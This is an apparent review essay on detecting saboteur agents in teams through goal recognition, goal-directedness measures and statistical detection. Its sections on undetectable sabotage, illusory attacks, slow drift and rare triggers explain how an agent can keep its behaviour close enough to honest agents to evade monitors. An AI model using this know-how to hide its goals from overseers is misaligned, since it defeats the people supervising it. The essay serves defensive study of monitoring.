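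The discard penalty can also determine what the observer takes the cause to be. If the robot is heading for A, a real move to the west adds two moves, one west and one back. Ignoring the penalty for missing observations, a planner with a discard penalty above 2 treats the westward move as a real detour, and one with a penalty below 2 treats it as a false reading. Sohrabi and colleagues found that changing the weights made no significant difference to their results, but they measured how well the method recovered goals and plans, not whether it identified the cause of a residual. They list sensor faults, an actor's mistakes and deliberate obfuscation by malware among the reasons for unreliable observations, and the method applies the same penalty to all of them.

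The total penalty would be a useful warning, but the method loses it by scaling the plans' scores against one another.

### Lowering confidence when behavior looks irrational

Wasteful behavior can make a recognizer more confident. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, describe a walker on a grid who takes the best route toward one of three goals, then walks in a loop back to the same cell. With β, the inverse temperature, set to 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives the walker's apparent goal a probability of 0.969 before the loop and 0.984 after it. The formula's denominator is 1 + exp(βΔ), where Δ is the extra cost of the observed route. The 1 lowers the leading goal's score most, but its effect fades as Δ grows for every goal. With enough wasted movement, the ratio formula that Vered and colleagues use instead favors whichever goal has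 the highest cost to reach.

Masters and Sardina correct this with a rationality measure, the highest of Vered and colleagues' ratios before scaling:

RM = max over G of [cost of the best route to G] / [cost of the best route to G that includes the observations]

They then set β = RM^γ, where γ controls how quickly confidence falls, and make the probability of each goal proportional to exp(−βΔ). With γ set to 2, the walker's apparent goal has a probability of 0.98 before the first loop, 0.58 after one, 0.43 after two and 0.34 after ten. The ranking of the goals never changes, but their probabilities approach one third each.

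Suppose A, B and C are each ten steps from the start of the warehouse. After five moves north and five west, the saboteur is still ten steps from A, so its shortest possible route to A is now 20 steps instead of 10, and its RM is 0.5. With γ set to 2, the probability of A is 0.86. For an honest robot that went north seven times and once in each other direction, RM is 0.71 and the probability of A is 0.996. The saboteur's lower RM and probability are a warning sign that was missing from the closed-set posterior of 0.9999. But the probability depends heavily on γ, and setting γ to 4 lowers the saboteur's probability of A to 0.48.

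Masters and Sardina suggest that low confidence could flag possible deception and that a very low RM could prompt extra surveillance. But they name drunkenness and an unexpected cost model as other possible reasons for odd behavior. A robot that wandered for ten moves and returned to its starting point would have an RM of 0.5, the same as the saboteur. The observer has to examine the wasted moves to tell the two apart.

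### Looking for a pattern

All five of the moves that A doesn't explain go west. If they were random errors spread evenly over the three other directions, the probability that all five would go the same way would be (1/3)⁴, or 1/81. For three errors it would be 1/9, and for ten it would be 1/19,683, so a shared direction becomes more informative as the number of unexplained moves grows.

The observer should choose which pattern to test for before it looks at the moves, because random errors might also happen to cluster in the morning, near one shelf or after every third delivery. An observer that checks 20 independent patterns, each with a 1 in 81 chance of appearing, will find at least one in about 22 percent of robots whose errors are purely random.

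A pattern in the robot's moves can rule out random error, but a bad wheel also produces a pattern. A bad wheel pulls the robot west on every job and in every aisle, whereas a robot heading for D should stop going west once it is level with D and should go around a pallet that blocks its way. The observer therefore learns more by watching the robot in different circumstances than by recording more moves in the same aisle.

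### Comparing a goal with a reflex

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a Bayesian test. A device responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, which may include randomness. An agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with some mistakes. The observer gives each description a prior probability of one half, averages predictions over many possible devices and, separately, over many possible goals, then updates by Bayes' rule.

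In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing four colored balloons. The possible devices chose each move based on the previous one and the kind of cell in front of the triangle, and an agent's possible goals were the four balloons. The test favored a device by more than 200 million to 1 when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to 1 when it went straight to a balloon. The test also favored an agent, by about 98,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, so behavior can look purposeful even when it is inefficient.

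The test can miss a purpose that isn't on its list of goals. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. When the agent description required a single fixed goal, the device description fit the run better by about a trillion to 1. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change, the agent description was easily the better fit.

The warehouse has the same problem. Suppose the device is the learning catch-all, which adapts to how often the robot goes in each direction, and the agent's possible goals are A, B and C. The formula in *Agents and Devices* that averages over all rates of error gives the saboteur a 90 percent probability of being a device after ten moves, and odds of 289 to 1 in favor of a device after twenty. If the observer adds D to the goals, the odds favor an agent by 1.7 to 1 after ten moves and 3.7 to 1 after twenty. An observer that uses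 only its listed goals may therefore mistake a saboteur for a faulty machine.

Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version that considers every goal a computer program could specify, giving shorter programs more weight. It cannot be computed exactly. If the devices also include every program, some of them imitate agents, so an agent description can fit the behavior better than a device description only by a limited margin.

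### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behavior than random choice does. For a single decision with n options, their measure, MEG, is:

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(action)] − ln(1/n)

Here π_β is the usual choice model with inverse temperature β, and E is the average over the actor's behavior. In the paper's example, a mouse that can go left or right turns toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

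The table applies the formula to the warehouse, with both north and west counting as moves toward D.

| Robot | Toward A | Toward B | Toward D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest robot bound for A | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Saboteur bound for D | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The saboteur is more goal-directed toward D than the honest robot is toward A. It also scores higher for B than for A, although it never goes east. This happens because β may be negative, so avoiding something can score as highly as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving the score a minus sign when β is negative would separate avoidance from pursuit.

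When nobody knows the goal, the observer can take the highest score over a class of goals. If the class contains every way of valuing the four directions, the saboteur scores 0.69 even if nobody thought of D. But a robot with jammed steering that can only go west scores 1.39, the maximum, because the goal "go west" predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by scoring goals over outcomes, such as where the robot ends up, instead of over moves.

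The observer no longer needs a list of goals, but it still has to choose which outcomes to measure. If the saboteur is trying to drain a battery and the observer measures only locations, the score may be misleadingly low. One of the paper's theorems helps a little, because it shows that an actor that can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the distant one. For example, if cutting the power depends only on reaching the fuse box at D, the observer can detect the purpose by measuring locations, even if it never considered the power supply.

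MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid 10 squares long and 4 wide, with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the actor off course. As the actor behaved more randomly, its score fell toward zero, both for the true goal and for the best goal in a broad class. But the measure requires trying out different behaviors in the environment, so a recording of the actor isn't enough. The calculation may also be impractical in large environments, and a score can change with circumstances even if the actor stays the same.

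Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every score depends on how someone has modeled the actor and its goals. For example, a mouse going for a piece of cheese could be modeled as wanting that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also point out that the usual models contain only one actor. In their example, two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first can't tell which without a model of how the second reasons. Someone observing a team often has the same problem.

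Their objection is strongest against treating a score as a fact about the actor. MacDermott and colleagues already describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of purpose. Observers can still use the score as a warning if they compare robots under the same model and don't take a low score as proof of innocence.

### Testing whether any utility function fits

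Economists have a test that requires no list of goals, only records of what someone bought and what everything cost at the time. If a shopper chooses one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions among these choices. If a chain of such choices leads from basket x to basket y, she must never buy y when x would have cost strictly less.

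Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. The theorem excludes functions that are indifferent to everything, since those would explain any behavior. As *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains, if any remaining function fits, then so does one that is continuous, always increasing and concave, which roughly means that extra units of a good add less and less. A computer can run the test by looking for a utility level u and a positive weight λ for each choice such that, for every pair of choices s and t,

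u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t)

where p_t contains the prices and x_t the purchases. For N choices, this is a linear program with 2N unknowns and about N² constraints, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025).

Suppose a robot spends ten units of battery a day on trips west and north. On Monday, a trip west uses one unit and a trip north uses two. On Tuesday, these amounts are reversed. If the robot makes four trips west and three north on Monday, then three west and four north on Tuesday, it passes, because each day's trips would have needed eleven units on the other day. If it makes two trips west and four north on Monday, then four west and two north on Tuesday, it fails. On each day, it could have made the other day's trips with eight units, so it has revealed a strict preference for each combination over the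 other.

This test is easy to pass. If the robot could make fractions of a trip and picked a random way to use its battery each day, it would still pass in eight cases out of nine. If the battery needed for each trip never changed, it would always pass. The observer therefore needs to see many choices made under varied battery requirements. The warehouse robot's ten moves don't provide this, because they come with no figures for battery use.

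*Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) applies the theorem to adversaries' radar systems, with the radar's inputs in place of prices and its responses in place of purchases. The observer can then test whether the radar's behavior has a purpose without guessing what that purpose is. But many utility functions usually fit the same choices, and the test can't identify the right one.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the actor has no purpose, either. One careless choice is enough to violate GARP, so economists also calculate how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove every contradiction. The failing robot's budgets would have to shrink to 80 percent of their original size. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cautions that this fraction can equal one, a perfect score, even when the choices violate GARP. It also suggests testing consistency within one role at a time. A robot that received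 a new assignment on Monday night might fail a test covering Monday and Tuesday even though it followed its orders on both days.

### Purpose is not malice

A helpful teammate with an unlisted goal, like a saboteur, can act purposefully in ways that the listed goals don't explain. If one robot goes to D for spare batteries and another goes there to cut the power, both may have the same probability of making each move along the way. They then have the same expected score on every test of whether their behavior is purposeful, and their choices may satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) equally well.

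The observer has to judge harm separately, from the effects on the team's task. One way is to compare what the team would achieve if the robot did its usual job with what it will achieve given what the robot is doing:

Harm = E[team's result | usual job] − E[team's result | observed behavior]

Suppose the team normally delivers 100 loads per shift. The trip for batteries makes the team miss two deliveries while the robot is away but prevents a breakdown that would have made it miss five, so the harm is −3. Cutting the power makes the team miss 40 deliveries, so the harm is 40. The observer can make this comparison without naming the robot's goal, but it needs to know what the robot could affect at D. Before the robot arrives, the observer can only forecast the harm.

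The measure of the team's result must also include everything worth protecting, such as customer records. Harm counts as sabotage only if it is deliberate, since a robot with a bad wheel may block an aisle and harm the team more than a minor saboteur would.

### How many warnings are true?

Even a good detector produces mostly false warnings if sabotage is rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 episodes involves a saboteur, and the detector flags 90 percent of saboteurs and 1 percent of everyone else. On average, 1,000 episodes then produce 0.9 true warnings and 9.99 false ones, so only about 8.3 percent of the warnings are true.

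Catching every saboteur would raise this figure only to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent. The figure would be about 13 percent for the warehouse test that counts how many of 80 moves are off course.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a system produces a million audit records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 must wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real.

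In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argue that ordinary network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless, and that operators need to know what an anomaly means before they can act on it. An unlisted goal raises the same problem, which better statistics alone won't solve. A detector may correctly report that no listed goal fits and still give no reason to suspect sabotage.

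Suppose 1,000 episodes include one saboteur, 20 helpful robots with unlisted goals and 979 robots with listed goals. A detector flags 90 percent of robots with unlisted goals, whether they are helpful or hostile, and 1 percent of the rest. It produces 28.7 warnings on average. About two-thirds of these come from robots with unlisted goals, but only 3.1 percent come from the saboteur.

More tests of purpose would hardly help. A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of warnings that come from saboteurs to only 4.7 percent, even if its errors were independent of the first test's. A perfect test would flag all 21 robots with unlisted goals, only one of which is a saboteur, so the share could never exceed 1 in 21. But if the observer follows the first test with a harm assessment that flags 80 percent of saboteurs and 5 percent of harmless robots, 34 percent of the remaining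 warnings come from saboteurs. This assumes that the saboteur's effects on the team are visible in time and that the harm assessment doesn't make its mistakes about the same robots as the first test.

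## Can a saboteur pursue an unlisted goal without leaving unexplained behavior?

A saboteur can pursue an unlisted goal without leaving unexplained behavior if honest robots would produce the same observations with the same probabilities. A test that flags 1 percent of honest robots would then also flag 1 percent of saboteurs, so a flagged robot would be no more likely to be a saboteur than any other. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) show that no test can do better than guessing when the KL divergence between the two distributions of observations is zero.

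How much a saboteur can do without leaving unexplained behavior depends on what the observer records. Suppose honest robots heading for A go west on a tenth of their moves, whether or not a cart is near. A saboteur goes in each direction as often as they do, but it goes west whenever, and only when, a cart with an urgent load is near, to block it. If such a cart is near on a random tenth of all moves, an observer that records only directions never gains any evidence against the saboteur, while one that also records the carts reaches odds of 100 to 1 that the robot is a saboteur after about 14 moves.

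### Speed and exposure

If the distributions differ at all, evidence accumulates at a rate equal to their KL divergence. With natural logarithms, evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The saboteur that split its moves evenly between north and west revealed 0.64 nats per move relative to A, the closest listed goal. A more careful saboteur could reveal much less.

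Suppose two saboteurs drift west while trying to pass for robots heading for A. The fast one goes north on 70 percent of its moves and west on 30 percent. The slow one goes north on 70 percent, west on 15 percent, east on 5 percent and south on 10 percent. Honest robots also go north on 70 percent of their moves, so a test that counts only northward moves can't detect either saboteur. The full distributions give:

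KL(fast, A) = 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.33

KL(slow, A) = 0.15 ln(0.15 / 0.1) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.1) ≈ 0.026

Directions with equal probabilities contribute nothing to these sums.

| | Fast saboteur | Slow saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Average drift west per move | 0.3 squares | 0.1 squares |
| Evidence per move | 0.33 nats | 0.026 nats |
| Moves needed to drift three squares | 10 | 30 |
| Evidence given away by then | 3.3 nats | 0.8 nats |
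| Chance that the best test has flagged it by then | 54% | 13% |
| Moves until the evidence averages 100 to 1 | 14 | 176 |
| The same for an observer using the learning catch-all | About 36 | About 440 |

The best test here, which flags 1 percent of honest robots, uses the saboteur's exact move probabilities. A real observer would not know them. The learning catch-all in the last row has to estimate them, and the slow saboteur would have drifted about 44 squares by then.

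For small drifts, a simple formula relates speed to exposure. If d is the average drift per move and σ² is the variance of an honest robot's sideways movement per move, a saboteur gives away at least about

d² / (2σ²)

nats per move. In the warehouse, σ² is 0.2, so this is 2.5d². Covering a distance s takes s/d moves and gives away about 2.5sd nats in total. A saboteur that halves its speed therefore gives away a quarter as much evidence per move and half as much over the whole distance.

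Even a patient saboteur still has to drift more slowly the farther it goes if it wants to keep its exposure the same. Drifting s squares over n moves gives away about 2.5s²/n nats in total, so going twice as far for the same exposure takes four times as many moves. The slow saboteur could drift six squares instead of three while giving away about 0.8 nats, but it would need 120 moves instead of 30. Honest robots also wander sideways by chance, typically by about 2.4 squares in 30 moves and 4.9 in 120, and the saboteur's drift has to stay hidden within this wandering.

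Research on hidden communication has found the same relationship. According to *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015), the amount of information a sender can transmit without much risk of detection grows only with the square root of the transmission's length. Repeating a transmission makes detection more likely, and a saboteur can't repeat a fairly safe trip indefinitely for the same reason: an observer that keeps records can combine the evidence from every trip.

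The total evidence also limits how accurate any test can be. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which in one common form is:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½ exp(−total KL)

After the slow saboteur's first 30 moves, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.23, however clever the test.

The saboteur can go slowly only if the job lasts long enough. If A is ten squares north, an honest robot gets there in about 17 moves, and in that time the slow saboteur drifts only 1.7 squares. To drift three squares in 17 moves, it would have to reveal at least 1.3 nats of information.

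### Hiding a goal among listed goals

Work on deceptive planning usually covers how an actor can hide which of several listed goals it is pursuing, rather than an unlisted one. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. They call a step deceptive if the observer doesn't rank the real destination above every other. Their observer uses Ramírez and Geffner's method and doesn't expect deception.

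One experiment tested several strategies on 50 problems using maps from computer games, each with three extra goals. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9. One strategy went to a false goal first and misled the observer for as long as possible, but its paths averaged 375.2. Another was just as deceptive with an average of 248.7, 15 percent longer than the shortest paths. Two other strategies produced slightly shorter paths than that but didn't always mislead the observer. Even among the shortest paths, 40 percent still misled the observer halfway to the point where deception becomes impossible.

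That point exists because every path gives its goal away once it is close enough. If a is the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to a false goal, and c the distance between the two goals, the observer ranks the real goal above the false one within a distance of

(a + c − b) / 2

from the real goal. For two goals that are eight steps apart and equally far from the start, the distance is four steps. But the formula assumes that the real goal is on the observer's list. If it isn't, the observer has to notice that the robot has stopped at a place no listed goal explains.

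Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, studied an observer that sees only part of what the actor does. In one of their domains, a robot stacks blocks, and the observer can tell whether it is lifting or putting down a block but not which one. Their planner looks for a plan that achieves the real goal and leaves the observer with at least k possible goals.

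The tests covered 35 problems in three domains, with k set to five. The obfuscated plans produced an average of 6.9 to 9.3 observations, depending on the domain, compared with 5.3 to 6.9 for plans designed to make the goal clear. The obfuscated plans were longer because they included actions that only wasted time. In one example, an ordinary plan took six actions and the obfuscated plan took twelve. When the observer could identify the block in the robot's hand, the planner had to find a different plan, which also took twelve actions.

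Both studies show that an actor can mislead an observer that only ranks the goals on its list. But if the observer also checks how well the best goal fits, the detours and wasted actions may count as unexplained behavior. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues) extends deceptive planning to problems other than finding a path, where wasted effort may be harder to recognize.

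### Straying from a supervisor's instructions

*Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) comes closer to the problem of a saboteur in a team. A supervisor tells an agent how to behave and watches where it goes. The agent has its own task and looks for the way to achieve it with the smallest KL divergence from the supervisor's instructions. The divergence of a whole path is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

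In one experiment, the agent moved around a 20 by 20 grid where 30 percent of its moves went in a random wrong direction. The supervisor wanted it to visit a yellow square and then a green one. The agent's own goal was to have a 30 percent chance of reaching a red square. If it followed the supervisor's instructions, its chance of reaching the red square was 3 in 100,000.

Under the best deceptive plan, the agent followed the instructions until it reached the yellow square, then headed for the red one, so that its change of direction could look like chance. The plan's total divergence was 2.975 nats. With looser instructions, under which an honest agent would reach the red square about 7 times in 1,000, the total was only 0.899 nats.

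Most of this evidence comes from the outcome. An observer that recorded only whether the agent reached the red square would gain, under the stricter instructions,

0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.00003) + 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.99997) ≈ 2.5

nats on average. Under the looser ones, it would gain about 0.88. The agent could disguise its route well but couldn't hide that it was reaching a place honest agents rarely reach. For an observer hoping to prevent harm, this is a serious weakness, because much of the evidence may arrive only when the saboteur does.

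### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues studied an adversary that changes what a victim agent observes. The adversary tries to reduce the victim's reward while keeping the sequence of observations statistically close to normal.

In their simplest example, the world starts in one of two states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and the victim chooses an action based on the state it observes. An adversary that always shows the wrong state reduces the victim's average reward from 1 to 0, but it also swaps the frequencies of the two observations, which the victim could notice. An adversary that shows the wrong state less often can leave the frequencies unchanged, but it does less damage, because the victim then gets an average reward of 1/6.

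The main experiments used four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a detector on normal runs and set its false-alarm rate to about 3 percent. At the larger of two limits on how much the adversary could change each observation, the detector caught 96 to 100 percent of attacks by an established method that does not try to avoid detection, but at most 3.7 percent of the illusory attacks. The illusory attacks did nearly as much damage as the established ones in the pole-balancing task, and about 67 to 70 percent as much in the other three.

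The detector flagged about 3 percent of attacks designed to have a KL divergence of exactly zero. This is roughly its false-alarm rate on normal runs, as the theory predicts. These attacks did between 16 and 96 percent as much damage as the established attacks, depending on the task.

In a small study, ten people watched videos of two of the tasks. They judged 32 percent of the illusory attacks suspicious, compared with 34 percent of normal runs and 81 percent of the established attacks.

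A different detector might catch the illusory attacks with a nonzero divergence, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted those attacks to the sensitivity of the detector they were testing. In one task, that detector flagged none of the attacks but 3.1 percent of normal runs, so over many runs the attacks might have stood out by causing too few alarms. The adversary also had a model of how the normal environment behaves. A saboteur in a team would have to disguise its own behavior, which may give it less freedom than altering another agent's observations. But if it could tamper with the observer's cameras, the observer would face a very similar attack.

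### Omission, delay and rare triggers

Sabotage doesn't always require unusual actions, although heading for an unusual place does. For example, a warehouse robot could do harm by failing to report a leaking battery. Suppose honest robots report 90 percent of the leaks they pass and the saboteur reports none. Each unreported leak provides ln(1 / 0.1), or 2.3 nats, of evidence for sabotage, but only if the observer knows about the leak. Otherwise, the saboteur's trip looks normal until the battery fails.

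Delay leaves more evidence, but an observer may take time to notice it. Suppose an honest delivery takes ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, and a saboteur's takes eleven. By the formula for drift, each delivery provides 1² / (2 × 2²), or 0.125 nats, of evidence on average. An observer that knew how the saboteur behaved would need about 37 deliveries to reach average odds of 100 to 1, and those deliveries would be a minute late on average.

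A saboteur with a rare trigger may leave no evidence for a long time. Suppose it behaves just like an honest robot until the fire alarm fails, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on each move. There is a 61 percent chance that the alarm won't fail in the first 500 moves, and an observer that sees no failure has learned nothing about whether the robot is a saboteur. When the alarm does fail, the saboteur's behavior may be obviously unusual, but a single action may be enough to do the harm. Averaging the evidence over all the moves gives a low rate, which hides the fact that the evidence arrives all at once.

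A long honest record can also delay detection after the saboteur changes its behavior. If the observer compares A with the slow saboteur's move probabilities and adds up the evidence from the start, a hundred honest moves shift the total by about 2.9 nats toward A. Cancelling that shift takes about 110 of the slow saboteur's moves. The detector in *Illusory Attacks* used CUSUM, which keeps a running total of suspicious evidence and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. A robot therefore can't accumulate evidence of honesty to offset later sabotage, but frequent resets also give honest robots more chances to set off a false alarm.

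### Giving the saboteur less room

An observer may be able to detect a saboteur sooner by recording more kinds of behavior. Karabag and colleagues use the data processing inequality, which implies that discarding observations can never increase the KL divergence. Suppose the slow saboteur uses its radio on 20 percent of its moves, while honest robots do so on 10 percent. If radio use doesn't depend on direction, recording it raises the divergence by 0.044 nats per move, to 0.071. The observer then needs about 65 moves instead of 176 to reach average odds of 100 to 1. But the observer must also know how honest robots use their radios, and recording radio use won't help if the saboteur uses its radio the same way.

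Watching for longer also helps if the saboteur keeps leaving some evidence and the observer keeps its records from one job to the next. It doesn't help against a saboteur that is still waiting for its trigger.

The team can also arrange its work so that honest and harmful behavior have to differ. Karabag and colleagues tried this on a 4 by 4 grid, choosing the supervisor's instructions to maximize the evidence that even the best deceptive agent would reveal. The resulting instructions kept honest agents away from the red squares. The deceptive agent still revealed only about 0.15 nats of evidence, on a small grid where moves often didn't go as intended.

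Their method requires the supervisor to know the agent's secret goal, which isn't possible when the observer hasn't listed that goal. But the team can still protect places and equipment where almost any misuse would be harmful, without guessing who might misuse them or why. If honest robots enter the fuse room on only 1 trip in 1,000, a saboteur that was certain to enter provides 6.9 nats of evidence against itself by doing so. If honest robots enter on every second trip, it provides only 0.7. Keeping other robots out of the room therefore makes an intruder easier to detect, but it doesn't help when the saboteur is the robot assigned to maintain the fuses.

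## How can new candidate goals be generated while the agent is still acting?

An observer that notices a warehouse robot drifting west still doesn't know the robot's goal. If the observer can add the northwest corner, D, to its candidate goals while the robot is on its way, it can predict the rest of the route and protect whatever is at D. To do this, it needs a way to generate goals it wasn't given.

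### Building goals from facts

Pattison and Long's recognizer, AUTOGRAPH, starts from the domain model and the observed actions, and scores possible goal states built from the model's facts. It has no plan library and no list of complete goals.

Jun Hong's *Goal Recognition through Goal Graph Analysis* (2001) also does without a plan library. Hong's program builds a graph that links each observed action to the facts it changed, and those facts to the goals they fully or partly achieve. It then keeps the goals that are consistent with the actions so far. Someone still has to supply general goal templates, such as "some crate is in some room", but doesn't have to list every particular goal.

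The difficulty is that the number of goals grows exponentially with the number of facts. A goal can include or omit each fact, so every additional fact doubles the number of sets. Twenty facts allow about a million sets, and forty allow about a trillion. Many of these sets are impossible, since a crate can't be in two places at once, but excluding them only slows the growth. In a warehouse with ten crates and five places for each, a goal can assign each crate to one of the five places or leave it out. That gives 6¹⁰ goals, or about 60 million, and each additional crate multiplies the number by six.

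A recognizer can't run a planner for each of 60 million goals after every move, so it has to approximate. The simplest approximation is to score each fact separately and combine the highest-scoring ones. This is reasonable for deliveries, where each crate's destination has little to do with the others. It is riskier for sabotage. Opening a fuse box and switching off a sprinkler may each be routine maintenance, and scoring them separately won't show that the combination is dangerous.

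### Proposing goals from fragments

People seem to think of plausible goals without searching through all the possible ones. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people start from fragments of the behavior they see. Someone who sees a friend boil a kettle thinks of tea, because boiling water and making tea often go together. The observer then checks whether the friend's other actions fit with making tea.

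Their algorithm does this with a small, changing set of weighted guesses, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. After each action, it takes four steps:

1. It proposes N new goals that would complete something the actor has already done.
2. It simulates how an actor with each new goal would have planned from the beginning, and gives the goal a weight based on how well those plans explain all the actions so far.
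3. It multiplies the weight of each older goal by the probability of the latest action under that goal.
4. It draws N goals from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, then merges any duplicates.

Leaving out the details of the simulated plans, the weight of a new goal g is:

w(g) = P(g) · P(actions so far | g) / Q(g)

Here P(g) is the goal's prior probability and Q(g) is the probability that the proposer suggests it. The middle term comes from inverse planning, which infers probabilities from costs in the same way as recognition by planning. Dividing by Q(g) keeps a goal from gaining weight just because the proposer suggests it often. Without this correction, if the proposer suggested A nine times as often as D, A would receive nine times as much weight before the robot had done anything.

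Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm on Block Words, in which an actor stacks lettered blocks into a word. In their illustration, the actor puts an I on top of an N and a K, and the proposer suggests PINK. The actor then puts a T on the P. "Pink" still completes "ink" naturally, but an actor spelling it would not cover the P, so inverse planning gives PINK a low weight and the algorithm drops it.

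### The Block Words experiment

Earlier versions of the task gave the observer 5 to 20 candidate words. Here the word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possibilities. One hundred people each watched 8 of 16 scenarios. The animation paused at several points so they could add guesses or remove old ones, and they earned more for a correct guess if they had made few others.

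The researchers compared their algorithm with two alternatives. One considered every possible word from the start. The other only completed fragments, using statistics about which letters tend to follow one another, and did no inverse planning. The table gives results for the most accurate planner settings they reported. Accuracy is the average probability a method assigned to the true word.

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per action |
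|---|---|---|
| Proposals only, 20 guesses | 0.147 | 0.001 |
| Proposals and inverse planning, 2 guesses | 0.186 | 0.32 |
| Proposals and inverse planning, 20 guesses | 0.204 | 2.14 |
| Inverse planning for every word | 0.186 | 38 |

Checking the proposals against the actor's plans clearly helped. Checking every word took about 18 times as long as checking 20 guesses and was no more accurate. With only two guesses, however, results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.225), so an observer with one chance to catch a saboteur would want more guesses.

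The algorithm's guesses were also more similar to people's than those of either alternative. On a scale where identical distributions score 1, it scored between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for the method that checked every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. Two groups of people scored 0.44 when compared with each other. The researchers left out 175 of the 800 responses because participants had never updated their guesses or had never removed any.

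In some scenarios, the first few actions seemed to spell one word but were preparation for another. In one of these, both the people and the algorithm still put a lot of weight on ATOM and CUSTOM after the eighth action. With so few guesses, the algorithm can fill its whole set with words that fit the early actions, and the true word then has no weight until the proposer generates it. The algorithm recovered sooner with larger sets. People held on to their early guesses longer, perhaps because they don't look for new ones after every action.

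In another scenario, the agent spelled CHUMP in a way that made JUMP and HUMP look likely. Most people didn't think of CHUMP until the twelfth and last action, and the algorithm with two guesses didn't propose it any sooner. The method that considered every word gave it a substantial probability two actions earlier. CHUMP was therefore plausible by then, and most people missed it only because it hadn't come to mind.

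### Language models as proposers

A language model can generate candidate goals for almost any setting that someone can describe to it. Letter statistics are more limited because they can generate candidate words but not, for example, reasons for entering a fuse room.

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a game-playing agent that asks a language model what strategy another player might be following. The model also uses each hypothesis to predict what the player will do next. After a correct prediction r is 1, after a wrong one it is −1, and the hypothesis's score V changes as follows:

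V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

The agent relies on a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. If the score starts at zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row. A single wrong prediction always pushes the score below 0.7, because even a perfect score of 1 would drop to 0.4.

Cross and colleagues ran the agent, with GPT-4 as its language model, five times in each of 30 scenarios. In a two-player version of rock, paper, scissors, it earned more than all five comparison agents in all nine scenarios. Against an opponent that always played rock, it averaged 50.5 points, compared with 17.9 for the next best agent. It also came first in all three cooking scenarios and in six of eight games with eight players. A reinforcement learning agent did better overall in the prisoner's dilemma, apparently because it collected resources more efficiently. Versions of the agent that generated hypotheses without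 scoring them did worse, so the model's first guess wasn't enough.

One of the eight-player games resembles a team with a saboteur. Two-thirds of the other players always chose scissors, and the rest followed a strategy that could beat any player who adapted to that majority. The agent averaged −2.6 points, largely because the minority exploited it heavily in one game.

If no hypothesis scores 0.7, the agent uses the newest one. This makes sense for a player that has to act. An observer looking for sabotage could treat the same event as a warning, since it means that none of the several explanations generated so far predicts what the actor does.

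*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents thought-tracing, a method closer to the algorithm for Block Words. It keeps four descriptions of what a person may be thinking. After each action, a language model revises the descriptions and rates how likely each one made the action, on a six-step scale from below 10 percent to around 90 percent. The method then scales the four ratings to sum to one, which hides whether all four descriptions fit poorly, as also happens in a recognizer with a closed list.

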